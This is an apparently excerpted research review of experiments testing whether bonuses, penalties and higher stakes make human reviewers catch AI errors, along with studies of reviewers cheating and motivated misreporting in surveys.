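Of the 2,784 reviewers, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable views were less accurate and accepted more wrong figures, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues report that these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. The 1,554 reviewers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

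Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make reviewers noticeably more suspicious of the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers may already have had firm opinions about AI that a few examples couldn't change, or may have judged each figure on its own.

Sceptics had an advantage in this experiment that they would not have in most jobs. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who flagged everything would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. If the AI were right 90% of the time, someone who flagged everything would be right only 10% of the time. Sceptics would probably still find more of the errors, but their mistaken corrections could make them less accurate overall. Attitudes to AI may also be correlated with other traits, such as carefulness, so changing a reviewer's opinion of AI might not change how well they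 check.

### A bonus worth an hour's pay

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems. They hired raters through Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Another AI system had already searched the web and given a verdict on each sentence. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which this fact-checking AI was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of them.

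Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The researchers tested this offer with three groups. The first worked without AI help, the second saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, and the third also saw its reasoning and verdicts. Other raters did the same work without a bonus.

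| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The two assisted comparisons are also less reliable than the first, because Jain and colleagues ran the assisted groups with a bonus a week after those without one.

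The bonus may have helped unassisted raters on harder sentences. Among the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, these raters were right 61.4% of the time without the bonus and 67.1% with it. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it may have been due to chance. The raters had not seen the AI's verdicts, so they were not correcting its errors. Their lower scores on these sentences suggest that people found them difficult too.

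The bonus did not stop the AI's wrong verdicts from misleading raters. On sentences the AI had got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts had about a third the odds of answering correctly that unassisted raters had, even though both groups could earn the bonus. At those odds, someone who would be right 67% of the time without help would be right only about 40% of the time with the AI's input. Even if the bonus's apparent benefit for unassisted raters was real, it was far too small to offset this harm.

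Raters who could earn the bonus spent longer on each sentence, so it seems to have increased their effort, but it brought little or no improvement in overall accuracy. Practice may have mattered more. Unassisted raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on these sentences in a later round, up from 67.3% earlier. Better raters may have been more likely to return, which could explain some of the improvement, but it still suggests that skill limited accuracy at least as much as effort did.

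The 80% threshold may also have weakened the incentive, because a threshold mainly motivates people who expect to finish close to it. A rater who expects to get 65% right has little hope of earning the bonus, and one who expects to get 90% right can earn it without trying harder.

### When people's answers train the next AI

If a bonus made reviewers more accurate, an employer who trained each new version of an AI on their labels could benefit every time. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, studied this cycle using the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection within a weight limit. They had three minutes for each of ten puzzles. The researchers could calculate the best possible value and score every answer as a percentage of it.

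Sühr and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the experiment, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Everyone received £2 if their average score reached 70%. To test bonuses, the researchers had 396 people solve the puzzles without AI help. Some could earn no bonus, while others received 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. The average score was 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

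Confusion about the bonus does not explain this result. The researchers gave another group the 10p bonus and a quiz to make sure they understood it. This group scored only 0.9 points higher than the original 10p group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 20p bonus was large in total, but it paid little for extra work. A typical participant received about £3.70 in bonuses on top of the £2, mostly for a score they would have reached anyway. In Sühr and colleagues' data, spending twice as long on a puzzle was associated with a score only about 2.2 percentage points higher. At that rate, someone who spent a minute on each puzzle would have had to work another ten minutes to earn about 45p more, or £2.70 an hour. The true return to extra time may be different, because slow and fast workers may differ in other ways. But if it was anywhere near this low, participants had little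 financial reason to try harder.

Other participants, all with the 10p bonus, received solutions from one of six AI models. The models' average scores ranged from about 72% to 92% of the best possible value. Participants who received the weakest model's solutions scored 89.4%, far better than the model. Those who received the strongest model's solutions scored 92.6%, and their improvement on the model was too small to distinguish from zero.

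Sühr and colleagues used these results to estimate what would happen if a company trained each new model on the answers people gave with the help of the last one. If the first model were weak, each new model would be better than the last until they reached about 92%, where people no longer improve on the model's answers. This estimate assumes that each new model would copy people's answers perfectly. The models in the experiment, however, had learned from the best solutions to the puzzles, not from people's answers.

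The researchers argue that bonuses are unlikely to change this cycle, because they made no difference to people working without AI. This assumes that a bonus would help people with an AI's answer no more than people without one. The experiment did not test this, because everyone who saw an AI's solution had the same bonus. A bonus might have more neglect to reduce among people who see an AI's answer, because they can copy it, while people without one have to attempt the puzzle anyway.

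Participants also sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the AI's, although the screen showed both values and the better solution would have earned them more. This mistake had nothing to do with the effort of solving the puzzle. When the AI was better, people followed it more often, but those who departed from it were more likely to submit something worse. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also overruled an AI when they should have followed it. In both cases people lost money by changing an answer, so it is far from certain that a larger bonus would have stopped them.

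### A small gain in a pilot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study of how well people answer exam questions with a chatbot's help, found a hint that a bonus can help people who work with AI. In one pilot before the main experiment, 100 people earned a flat $5 each. In another, 60 people each earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer.

Chang and colleagues compared the two pilots on mathematics questions, splitting the results by three levels of difficulty, the three AI models people were assigned to, and three kinds of answer. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 comparisons, and about 3 percentage points higher overall. People with the bonus also had slightly longer conversations with the chatbot. The researchers had worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, but the improvement was too small to suggest that it did.

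In 27 tosses, a fair coin would give a split of 19 to 8 or more uneven about 5% of the time. The evidence here is weaker than that because the same people contributed to several of the 27 comparisons, and because the researchers ran the pilots separately and did not assign people at random between them. A third of the comparisons involved answers that people gave without the chatbot. Chang and colleagues do not say how often people with the bonus rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, so the pilot provides no measure of undercorrection.

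### How large an effect could these experiments have missed?

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the bonus had no effect, or that the experiment had too few people to detect its effect. The table below shows the range of effects compatible with the results of two of the experiments, as 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. The conversions to percentage points for Jain and colleagues are approximate.

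| Experiment | Bonus | Estimated effect on accuracy or score | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no AI help | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | +1.6 points | −3 to +8 |
| Jain and colleagues, search results and evidence | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | −0.9 points | −7 to +4 |
| Sühr and colleagues, no AI help | 10p per point above 70% | +0.1 points | −1.4 to +1.6 |
| Sühr and colleagues, no AI help | 20p per point above 70% | −0.9 points | −2.4 to +0.7 |

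Jain and colleagues' experiment does not rule out a gain that many employers would pay for. The knapsack experiment nearly does, at least for that puzzle and those bonuses. Its figures adjust for the time people spent, which could hide a benefit if the bonus helped by making people take longer. But the unadjusted averages were also very close.

Beck and colleagues chose their sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting the effects they had planned for. The typing requirement changed accuracy by two points, a statistically significant effect, which gives a rough idea of what they could detect. The bonus comparison involved the same reviewers, also divided roughly in half, so it should have been about as precise. They would almost certainly have detected a gain of five points from the bonus, but could easily have missed a gain of one point. It is harder to tell whether the bonus worked differently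 for people who had to type, because that requires comparing two differences, each based on half the reviewers, which makes the margin of error about twice as large.

A very small gain in accuracy might not have been worth the money. The bonus cost an average of 7.5p per reviewer. If it had raised accuracy by two percentage points over a reviewer's ten tables, it would have produced one extra right answer for every five reviewers, at a cost of 37.5p, when the employer was already paying 19.5p for each table checked.

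Reviewers had room to improve. They caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or scope. A careful comparison with the table should have revealed most of the errors they missed in these groups, so more effort could have helped. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which figures to count. For one company, BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of reviewers accepted it, and seeing why it was right required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. A bonus might make such cases worse by encouraging people to act on a mistaken idea of the rules.

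Beck and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the time a reviewer spent and the share of figures they judged correctly. After they adjusted for other characteristics, slower reviewers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Extra care seems to have helped some reviewers find errors and led others to see errors that weren't there.

The economic model of checking also suggests that this bonus was far too small to matter. Reviewers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, which is worth 12p at £9 an hour. More than half of these figures were wrong, and reviewers caught about two-thirds of the errors. At those rates, a bonus alone would make checking worthwhile only if it paid about 31p for each right answer. The prize was worth less than 1p per table on average, and only 7.5p per table to someone certain of winning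 it.

If reviewers had cared only about pay, they would have accepted every figure, with or without the bonus. Instead they caught most of the errors, so motives other than the bonus must have accounted for most of their effort, and a small chance of 75p added little to those motives.

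## Do higher stakes or penalties work better than small bonuses?

The prize for checking emissions figures was worth less than a penny per table, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of larger sums. Other researchers have paid up to 50 cents for a right answer or charged people for wrong ones. In one of these experiments, a larger reward clearly reduced overreliance when people could find the AI's mistakes by looking closely. Money had weaker effects where people could hardly tell whether the AI was right, and in some cases it made them follow the AI more.

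Most of this evidence comes from people making decisions with an AI's advice, and some of those tasks are very different from label review. Holstein and colleagues describe the effect of pay on people with AI advice as largely unexplored.

### Mazes, where a careful look reveals the error

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people on Prolific which of four exits led out of a maze, with a simulated AI suggesting one. In the experiment on pay, 114 people worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is calculated the same way as the undercorrection rate.

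People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents than when they could earn 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the difference as 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46) on the scale of their statistical model rather than as a percentage. The scale appears to be log-odds. If so, the larger bonus divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 2.5. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents (95% interval 19% to 40%).

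The 50-cent bonus also justifies far more checking than the 1-cent bonus. The AI was wrong about one maze in four. If a check catches 80% of the errors and people value their time at $12 an hour, the 50-cent bonus makes up to 30 seconds of checking worthwhile, and the 1-cent bonus just over half a second.

The experiment had no group without a bonus, and everyone knew both rates, so people may have saved their effort for the 50-cent mazes and neglected the others. The result shows that they responded to the difference between the rates, but a 50-cent bonus might improve less on an ordinary flat fee. The researchers report only overreliance for this experiment, so people may also have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

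Half of the participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as well as its suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Drawing the route reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale, a much larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty had. If the scale is log-odds, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the route would accept about 8% of them with it. In a separate experiment, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. On small, easy mazes, where people could check the exit quickly anyway, drawing the route made no difference.

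This task resembles label review in the ways that matter most for checking, since the AI's answer and the evidence needed to test it are both available from the start. However, a maze has only one right exit, while many labels require judgment, and some participants said they enjoyed the puzzles. An employer could offer a similar aid to the drawn route by highlighting the table cell from which the AI took its figure.

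### Questions that harder work could not easily answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a task in which people had much less information to work with. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that an AI was likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

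The first two experiments did not pay for accuracy. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. Each cell below gives the figure for people with no money at stake, followed by the figure for people with the reward and penalty.

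| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Money raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they still did worse than people who had neither AI nor money at stake. Money clearly affected how often people declined to answer only in the two experiments with reminders, which suggests that people need to have the stakes in mind as they answer. But in those experiments the researchers had also stopped asking people how confident they were, a question that may have encouraged guessing, so the reminders may not be the reason.

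People with money at stake asked the AI for help less often. In the experiment where they first received reminders, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, anything that made people use it less would have improved their accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether money helps people tell good advice from bad.

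Many of these people would have earned more by declining to answer. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People who saw the AI's answers automatically and had money at stake answered 93% of the questions and got only 14% right. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, while declining all six would have cost them nothing.

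People probably answered because they believed the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average but were right only 17% of the time. Someone who thinks an answer is 74% likely to be right should give it, whether the reward and penalty are 10 cents or $10. Higher stakes can change that person's mind only by leading them to look for better evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

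The version with automatic answers most resembles reviewing pre-annotations, but the participants had no film stills to compare with the AI's answers. Most reviewers can see the item and usually cannot decline to label it.

In Haduong and Smith (2024), *Raising the Stakes*, workers on Mechanical Turk read hotel reviews and labelled each as genuine or fake. Being able to read the reviews didn't help them much. This is a real labelling task, although the workers gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

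One group earned a fixed sum, while the other stood to lose part of a bonus for every wrong answer. Each error cost 80 cents from a possible $2 on one set of eight hotel reviews, and 10 cents from a possible $1 on another set of eight. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, about the same as tossing a coin.

Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes led people to use the AI's advice more appropriately. When people had been wrong and the AI was right, those facing the 80-cent penalty were more likely to switch to its answer than those with fixed pay. When people had been right and the AI was wrong, the 80-cent group was no better than the fixed-pay group at keeping their own answer, and the group facing the 10-cent penalty was worse. In a second experiment, where the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, the 80-cent penalty brought no significant improvement,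 and people facing the 10-cent penalty were again more likely to give up a right answer.

These differences were extremely small. In the first experiment, the statistically significant ones were about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (every value in one group is above every value in the other). With only 85 people, a difference that small would normally be far from significant. The tests may have treated each judgment as a separate observation even though each person made many of them, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

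The 80-cent penalty was also weaker than its size suggests, because the third error used up the $2 bonus. For someone guessing at random, who makes about four errors in eight tries, getting one more answer right was worth about 12 cents on average in the high-stakes set and 10 cents in the low-stakes set. Participants who expected to do well may have felt more pressure. The experiment also can't show whether a loss motivates people more than an equal gain, because no group could earn the same sums as rewards.

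### Paying more for one kind of right answer

Money can also affect which answer people give without making them work harder. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Participants read a short description, made a prediction, saw an AI's estimate of the probability, and could then revise their answer. One group earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting no rearrest. A second group had these rewards reversed, and a third earned 27 cents for either correct prediction. Wrong answers earned nothing.

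Suppose the probability of a re-arrest is *r*. In the first group, predicting a re-arrest earns 36*r* cents on average and predicting none earns 18(1 − *r*), so people earn the most by predicting a re-arrest when *r* is above one third. In the second group, the threshold is two thirds. For a defendant with a 50% chance of re-arrest, the two groups should give opposite answers.

Participants could follow this rule without extra work, because the AI's estimate was on the screen and the researchers had told them it was calibrated. They also answered questions about the payment scheme and saw a reminder of it with each case. Fogliato and colleagues still found no evidence that the rewards affected people's decisions. Some participants may have felt that they owed an honest prediction, or that 18 cents was a poor reason to call someone a likely offender.

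The stakes were about equally high in all three groups, so this result does not show that larger sums fail. It matters for label review because an employer might pay more for catching a wrong label than for confirming a right one, hoping to make reviewers more suspicious, and the reviewers might still answer as before. However, predicting a re-arrest differs greatly from checking a label, because nobody can look up what a defendant will do over the next three years.

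### When more money means more reliance on the AI

Researchers have also found that performance pay leads people to rely more on an algorithm's advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, published in *Management Science*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) report a price-estimation experiment with almost 1,500 people. Some received fixed pay, some were paid for their own performance, and some competed in a tournament. The researchers also varied how they described the algorithm.

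*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract of the study, reports that financial incentives consistently led people to rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which incentives seemed to encourage people to put unproductive effort into their own judgments when they should have used the algorithm.

The accept-or-solve rule fits the older results better, because under that rule a larger reward always makes people more willing to solve items themselves. But people may also like to go by their own judgment, and that preference can outweigh the effort. Let *s* be the value they place on giving their own answer. The other symbols are the same as before: P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort cost, γ is the reward and β is the penalty. Accepting the AI's answer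 is then at least as good as solving the item when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (s − λ)/(γ + β)

If *s* is larger than λ, raising the reward or the penalty makes people accept more of the AI's answers. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and their *s* exceeds λ by 2p. With a reward of 10p and no penalty, they accept the AI's answers only if it is right at least 80% of the time. Raising the reward to 40p lowers that threshold to 65%, so they would accept answers from an AI that is right 75% of the time instead of rejecting them.

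As the stakes rise, the last term shrinks in either case, and people increasingly choose the answer they think is more likely to be right. They overrule the AI if they are confident in themselves and accept its answers if they are confident in the AI. They can do either without looking at the item more closely.

If the AI is usually better than the reviewer, following it more often raises accuracy, even though the reviewer also accepts more of its errors. But an employer who pays a penalty-based bonus to catch the AI's errors could end up catching fewer.

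The hotel review experiments only weakly support this idea. In the first, people facing penalties changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's, compared with 11.6% for those with fixed pay. In the second, people facing penalties changed slightly fewer, 11.5% compared with 12.6%. Price estimation also differs from most label review because people can move part of the way towards the algorithm's figure, while a reviewer usually has to accept a label or change it.

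### What set the mazes apart from label review

The maze experiment combined a sizeable reward for each right answer with errors that people could find by looking. The experiments on reviewing an AI's output each had only one of these features. Beck and colleagues' reviewers could find most of the wrong figures in the tables, but had almost nothing to gain by correcting them. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus worth an hour's pay, but their raters had to judge difficult sentences and reach a threshold that many could not expect to reach. These null results leave open whether a bonus of, say, 50 cents for each right label would make people catch more of the visible errors.

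Such a bonus would be expensive, because the employer would owe it even for labels that the AI got right. As the AI improves, the same bonus also makes less checking worthwhile. It justified 30 seconds of checking at the maze experiment's error rate of 25%, but would justify less than two and a half seconds at 2%.

Feedback may have helped too. Before the main part of the maze experiment, participants practised alone and with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they were right. The AI made mistakes during this practice, so people could learn that it was fallible and that they could solve mazes themselves. Participants in the hotel experiments never learned whether their answers were right, so anyone who trusted a poor AI, or their own poor judgment, had no way to discover the mistake, whatever the bonus.

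But feedback alone does not make people respond to pay. In the first part of their study, before the rewards applied, Fogliato and colleagues told half of their participants the true outcome of each case. The different rewards still had no apparent effect in the second part. People may have learned little about how to predict new cases from seeing how 15 defendants fared, whereas practice on a few mazes can teach someone how to check a route.

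The rules for excluding participants may also have hidden some of the effects of money. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, appeared distracted or used AI to answer the written questions. Fogliato and colleagues excluded 369 of their 862 participants for failing attention checks. Researchers have good reasons for this, but a person who is inattentive under a flat fee may be the very person a bonus would influence. An employer therefore cannot assume that the results apply to everyone who signs up for a labelling job.

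### Studies rarely explain what they pay

Experiments are hard to compare by bonus size because researchers set pay in so many ways. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Of these, 88 mentioned base pay or a bonus. Base pay appeared in 83, and 47 described both.

The payment schemes had little in common. One study paid everyone a flat $2.50. Another paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts, which could double a person's earnings. In a third, only the two annotators who earned the most virtual money received a bonus. Some papers reported the total payment, some reported an hourly rate, and some reported both.

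Kaur and colleagues found that researchers usually chose the amounts by rule of thumb and did not explain them. A few referred to the minimum wage or to a platform's recommendations. These are reasonable guides to fair pay, but they do not help a researcher decide how much to pay for a right answer to get people to check.

The missing details matter because the same maximum bonus can create very different incentives. A $2 bonus might come as 10 cents for each of 20 right answers, as a prize for reaching 80%, or as a sum that disappears after three errors. Someone who expects to get half the answers right would earn about $1 under the first scheme and almost certainly nothing under the second. If a paper mentions only "a bonus of up to $2", readers cannot work out what an extra minute of checking was worth. Studies of overreliance that do not test pay have the same problem, since the amount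 of neglect they find may depend partly on a payment scheme they barely describe.

Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers choose incentives to suit each study's aims and record their reasons in a standard template. They have also set up a public repository for payment schemes.

### A trial that varies only the penalty

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial that compares several penalties while keeping the reward the same, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers planned to recruit 400 people through Prolific to count objects in images under time pressure. Participants earn 25 cents for each right answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group.

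Each person completes one set of 30 tasks with AI recommendations available and another without them. The AI is right two thirds of the time. Participants can click to reveal its answer and click again to copy it. The researchers record both clicks, so they will be able to tell people who only consulted the AI from people who adopted its answer. In a third set, participants get AI recommendations only if they are willing to pay for them.

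Copying the AI earns money on average at all three penalties, but the accept-or-solve rule predicts that behaviour will differ between them. The last column below is for a hypothetical person who counts correctly 80% of the time and values the effort of counting at 6 cents.

| Penalty | Gain from a right answer instead of a wrong one | Average earnings from copying the AI | AI accuracy at which copying becomes worthwhile |
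|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 64% |
| 25 cents | 50 cents | 8.3 cents | 68% |
| 37.5 cents | 62.5 cents | 4.2 cents | 70.4% |

This person would copy an AI that is right two thirds of the time under the smallest penalty and count the objects under the two larger ones. The researchers themselves expect people facing larger penalties to offer to pay more for the AI. Both predictions could be correct, because larger penalties make any improvement in accuracy more valuable, whether it comes from the AI or from careful counting.

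Counting objects in an image is close to ordinary labelling, and people can find the AI's errors by counting for themselves. But in this trial they have to ask for the AI's answer, whereas people reviewing pre-annotations see it from the start. Every group in the trial also faces a penalty, so the results can show whether larger penalties work better than smaller ones, but not whether a penalty works better than a reward alone.

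Chupak and colleagues chose enough participants to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points between accuracy with and without AI. Comparisons between the penalty groups will be less precise. Based on the variation in the pilot data, comparing two groups of 133 people would reliably detect a difference in the AI's effect on accuracy only if that difference were about 5 points or more.

There are no published results yet. The researchers scheduled the experiment for September 30 to October 7, 2026, and the registry entry, last updated on September 15, lists no data or papers.

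## When does pay lead reviewers to cheat?

In experiments where the payment scheme let people earn money by reporting an answer they could see was wrong, many did so at least some of the time. One experiment found no clear difference in how many people cheated for a small sum and for one five times as large. None of these experiments involved people checking an AI's labels.

Label reviewers may cheat for a different reason, which is to save themselves work by accepting a label they know is wrong. Survey researchers have good evidence that people give false answers for this reason. A bonus for right labels never rewards accepting a wrong one if the employer grades the work properly. Reviewers can also pass the item to another AI. This appears to be rare on Prolific, and there are no experimental results yet on whether higher pay discourages or encourages it.

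### Three ways to accept the same wrong label

Suppose an AI gives a company's emissions as 4,120 tonnes when the table lists 4,210. One reviewer compares the figures carefully but overlooks the swapped digits, which is an honest mistake. Another glances at the table, sees a similar number and accepts the label, which is low effort. A third notices the error but clicks "Correct" to avoid typing the right figure. All three leave the same wrong label in the dataset, but only the third has cheated, if *cheating* means reporting something one knows to be false or unfounded.

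A reviewer who clicks "Correct" without opening the table is harder to classify. They may sincerely believe the label is right, because the AI usually is. But the employer is paying for a check, and if the reviewer knows the employer will take the click as evidence that they checked, they are also giving an unfounded report.

Employers need to know why reviewers fail to correct errors. Clearer rules may help reviewers who make honest mistakes, and a larger bonus may help those who barely look, but neither necessarily helps with reviewers who have found an error and prefer to hide it.

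Response times offer some clues. In *An experimental characterization of workers’ behavior and accuracy in crowdsourced tasks* (2021), Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Sánchez showed Mechanical Turk workers four diagrams of red and black dots. In one version of the task, they told workers which colour was more common according to earlier answers and asked whether they agreed. Anyone who disagreed had to count the dots of the other colour. On the two large diagrams, the stated colour was apparently red, although black dots outnumbered red 59 to 55.

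Of the first 100 workers to do this version, 47 got only two diagrams right, nearly always the two small ones. About 60% of these 47 answered all four questions within a minute, which is hardly enough time to count the dots. Only about 10% of the workers who got three or four right were that fast.

Christoforou and colleagues think some workers gave wrong answers intentionally to save time, but they call their evidence suggestive, not proof. A worker could have glanced at a diagram and believed the answer, especially since the red dots in one diagram cluster in the middle and look more numerous than they are. Another 100 workers were asked to name the more common colour, without a suggested answer or any need to count. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 67% for workers who could avoid counting by agreeing with a suggestion, so having that option made little difference to accuracy.

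Researchers can identify lies more reliably by ruling out other explanations for a false report. They can show people the right answer, so that poor eyesight or a hasty look can't be the cause. They can also ask people to report something random, such as the roll of a die that only they can see. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know that a fair die shows a six one time in six. If half of a large group reports a six, and everyone who rolled a six says so, about 40% of the people who rolled another number must have lied.

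### Lying when the right answer is on the screen

Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), in *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people to tell a robot whether its answers were right. Participants watched coloured circles light up in a certain order. They then watched iCub, a humanoid robot, try to point to the circles in the same order on a screen. It chose the right circle half the time. The screen also showed participants the right answer, and they pressed one of two keys to tell the robot whether it was right or wrong. Each person did this 100 times.

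A truthful answer earned €0.05. A lie earned €0.15 if it went undetected and cost €0.15 if the program "caught" it, which happened at random in one third of cases. A lie therefore paid an average of ⅔ × €0.15 − ⅓ × €0.15 = €0.05, the same as the truth. Schellen and colleagues chose these amounts so that people would have no financial reason to prefer lying or telling the truth. If the program had caught fewer lies, lying would have paid better.

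The 30 people in the analysis told the truth 73% of the time on average, with individual rates from 47% to 96%. The researchers excluded two people who almost never lied, and including them would raise the average to about 75%. People lied more often when the robot's answer was wrong, which meant telling it that the answer was right. A reviewer who did this would be knowingly accepting a wrong pre-annotation.

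But the rules openly offered money for lying, and the lies harmed nobody, so some participants probably saw them as moves in a game. Only 17 of the original 33 participants believed they were watching a live robot. Everyone also faced the same payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether a different amount of money would have changed how often people lied.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond monetary value*, varied the amount of pay. They asked 116 students to judge whether faces were male or female. Each face appeared for only 20 milliseconds between two masking images, which made the task extremely difficult. After each judgment, students saw the right answer and marked their own work by clicking "correct" or "wrong".

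Some students gained 0.2 yuan for each click on "correct" and lost 0.2 yuan for each click on "wrong", with a target of 10 yuan (about $1.50). Others gained or lost 1 yuan per click, with a target of 50 yuan (about $7.50). The rest played for points with no cash value. Students had up to five attempts to reach the target, each with 60 faces. To succeed, they had to claim at least 55 right answers in one attempt, when guessing would produce about 30.

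Chen and colleagues classed students as dishonest if they cheated on more than two faces in a single attempt. By this measure, 55% cheated for money and 77% cheated for points. The researchers explain the difference with *self-concept maintenance theory*, which holds that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Students may find it easier to excuse claiming undeserved points than taking undeserved money.

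The amount of money made no clear difference. With 10 yuan at stake, 59% of students cheated, compared with 52% with 50 yuan. But each group had fewer than 30 students. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these numbers runs from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 18, so the larger sum could have substantially reduced or increased cheating.

Students who cheated did so more as they went on. Among those who needed more than one attempt, the cheating rate rose from 19% in the first attempt to 54% in the last. A target that people can't reach honestly may therefore encourage cheating, which is a risk for employers who pay a bonus only above a certain score. However, the study had no comparison group without a target.

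In both experiments, people earned money simply by making a false claim. With an accuracy bonus, however, reviewers lose money by knowingly accepting a wrong label if the employer grades them on gold items. Other schemes are easier to exploit. If an employer pays for each correction without checking it, reviewers can profit by inventing errors. If the employer pays reviewers for agreeing with one another, they can all accept the AI's label, right or wrong. Under a flat fee, any answer that finishes the item sooner raises the reviewer's hourly earnings.

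### Saying "correct" to avoid more work

Survey researchers encountered false answers of this last kind, which they call motivated misreporting, long before AI systems proposed labels. Many surveys contain *filter questions*, such as whether someone bought any clothes last month. People who say yes must then say what they bought and how much it cost, while people who say no skip those questions.

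*Underreporting of Purchases in the CE*, a study of a survey about household spending, describes two ways of arranging filter questions and their follow-ups. In the *interleafed* format, the follow-up questions come immediately after each filter question, so people soon learn that a yes means more work and can answer no to avoid it. In the *grouped* format, all the filter questions come first, so people can't use this strategy because they haven't seen the follow-up questions yet.

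People say yes more often in the grouped format. This may be because some of them falsely say no in the interleafed format to shorten the interview, which is called *motivated misreporting*. But people also tend to say yes to any question, which is called *acquiescence*, so the extra yes answers in the grouped format might be false. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* describes a telephone survey that tested both explanations by comparing people's answers with administrative records. The researchers found strong support for motivated misreporting and less for acquiescence.

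This behaviour meets the definition of cheating when people know the true answer. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (2020) describes it as deliberate. It doesn't necessarily get worse with experience. *Motivated Misreporting in Web Panels* reports an experiment in which people answered filter questions in two consecutive months. The format affected their answers, but the researchers found no sign that misreporting increased in the second month.

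Label review resembles an interleafed survey when reviewers must replace any label they reject, since choosing "Incorrect" creates more work and choosing "Correct" finishes the item. Beck and colleagues drew on the survey research to predict that this requirement would reduce corrections, and their reviewers did miss more errors when they had to type the right figure.

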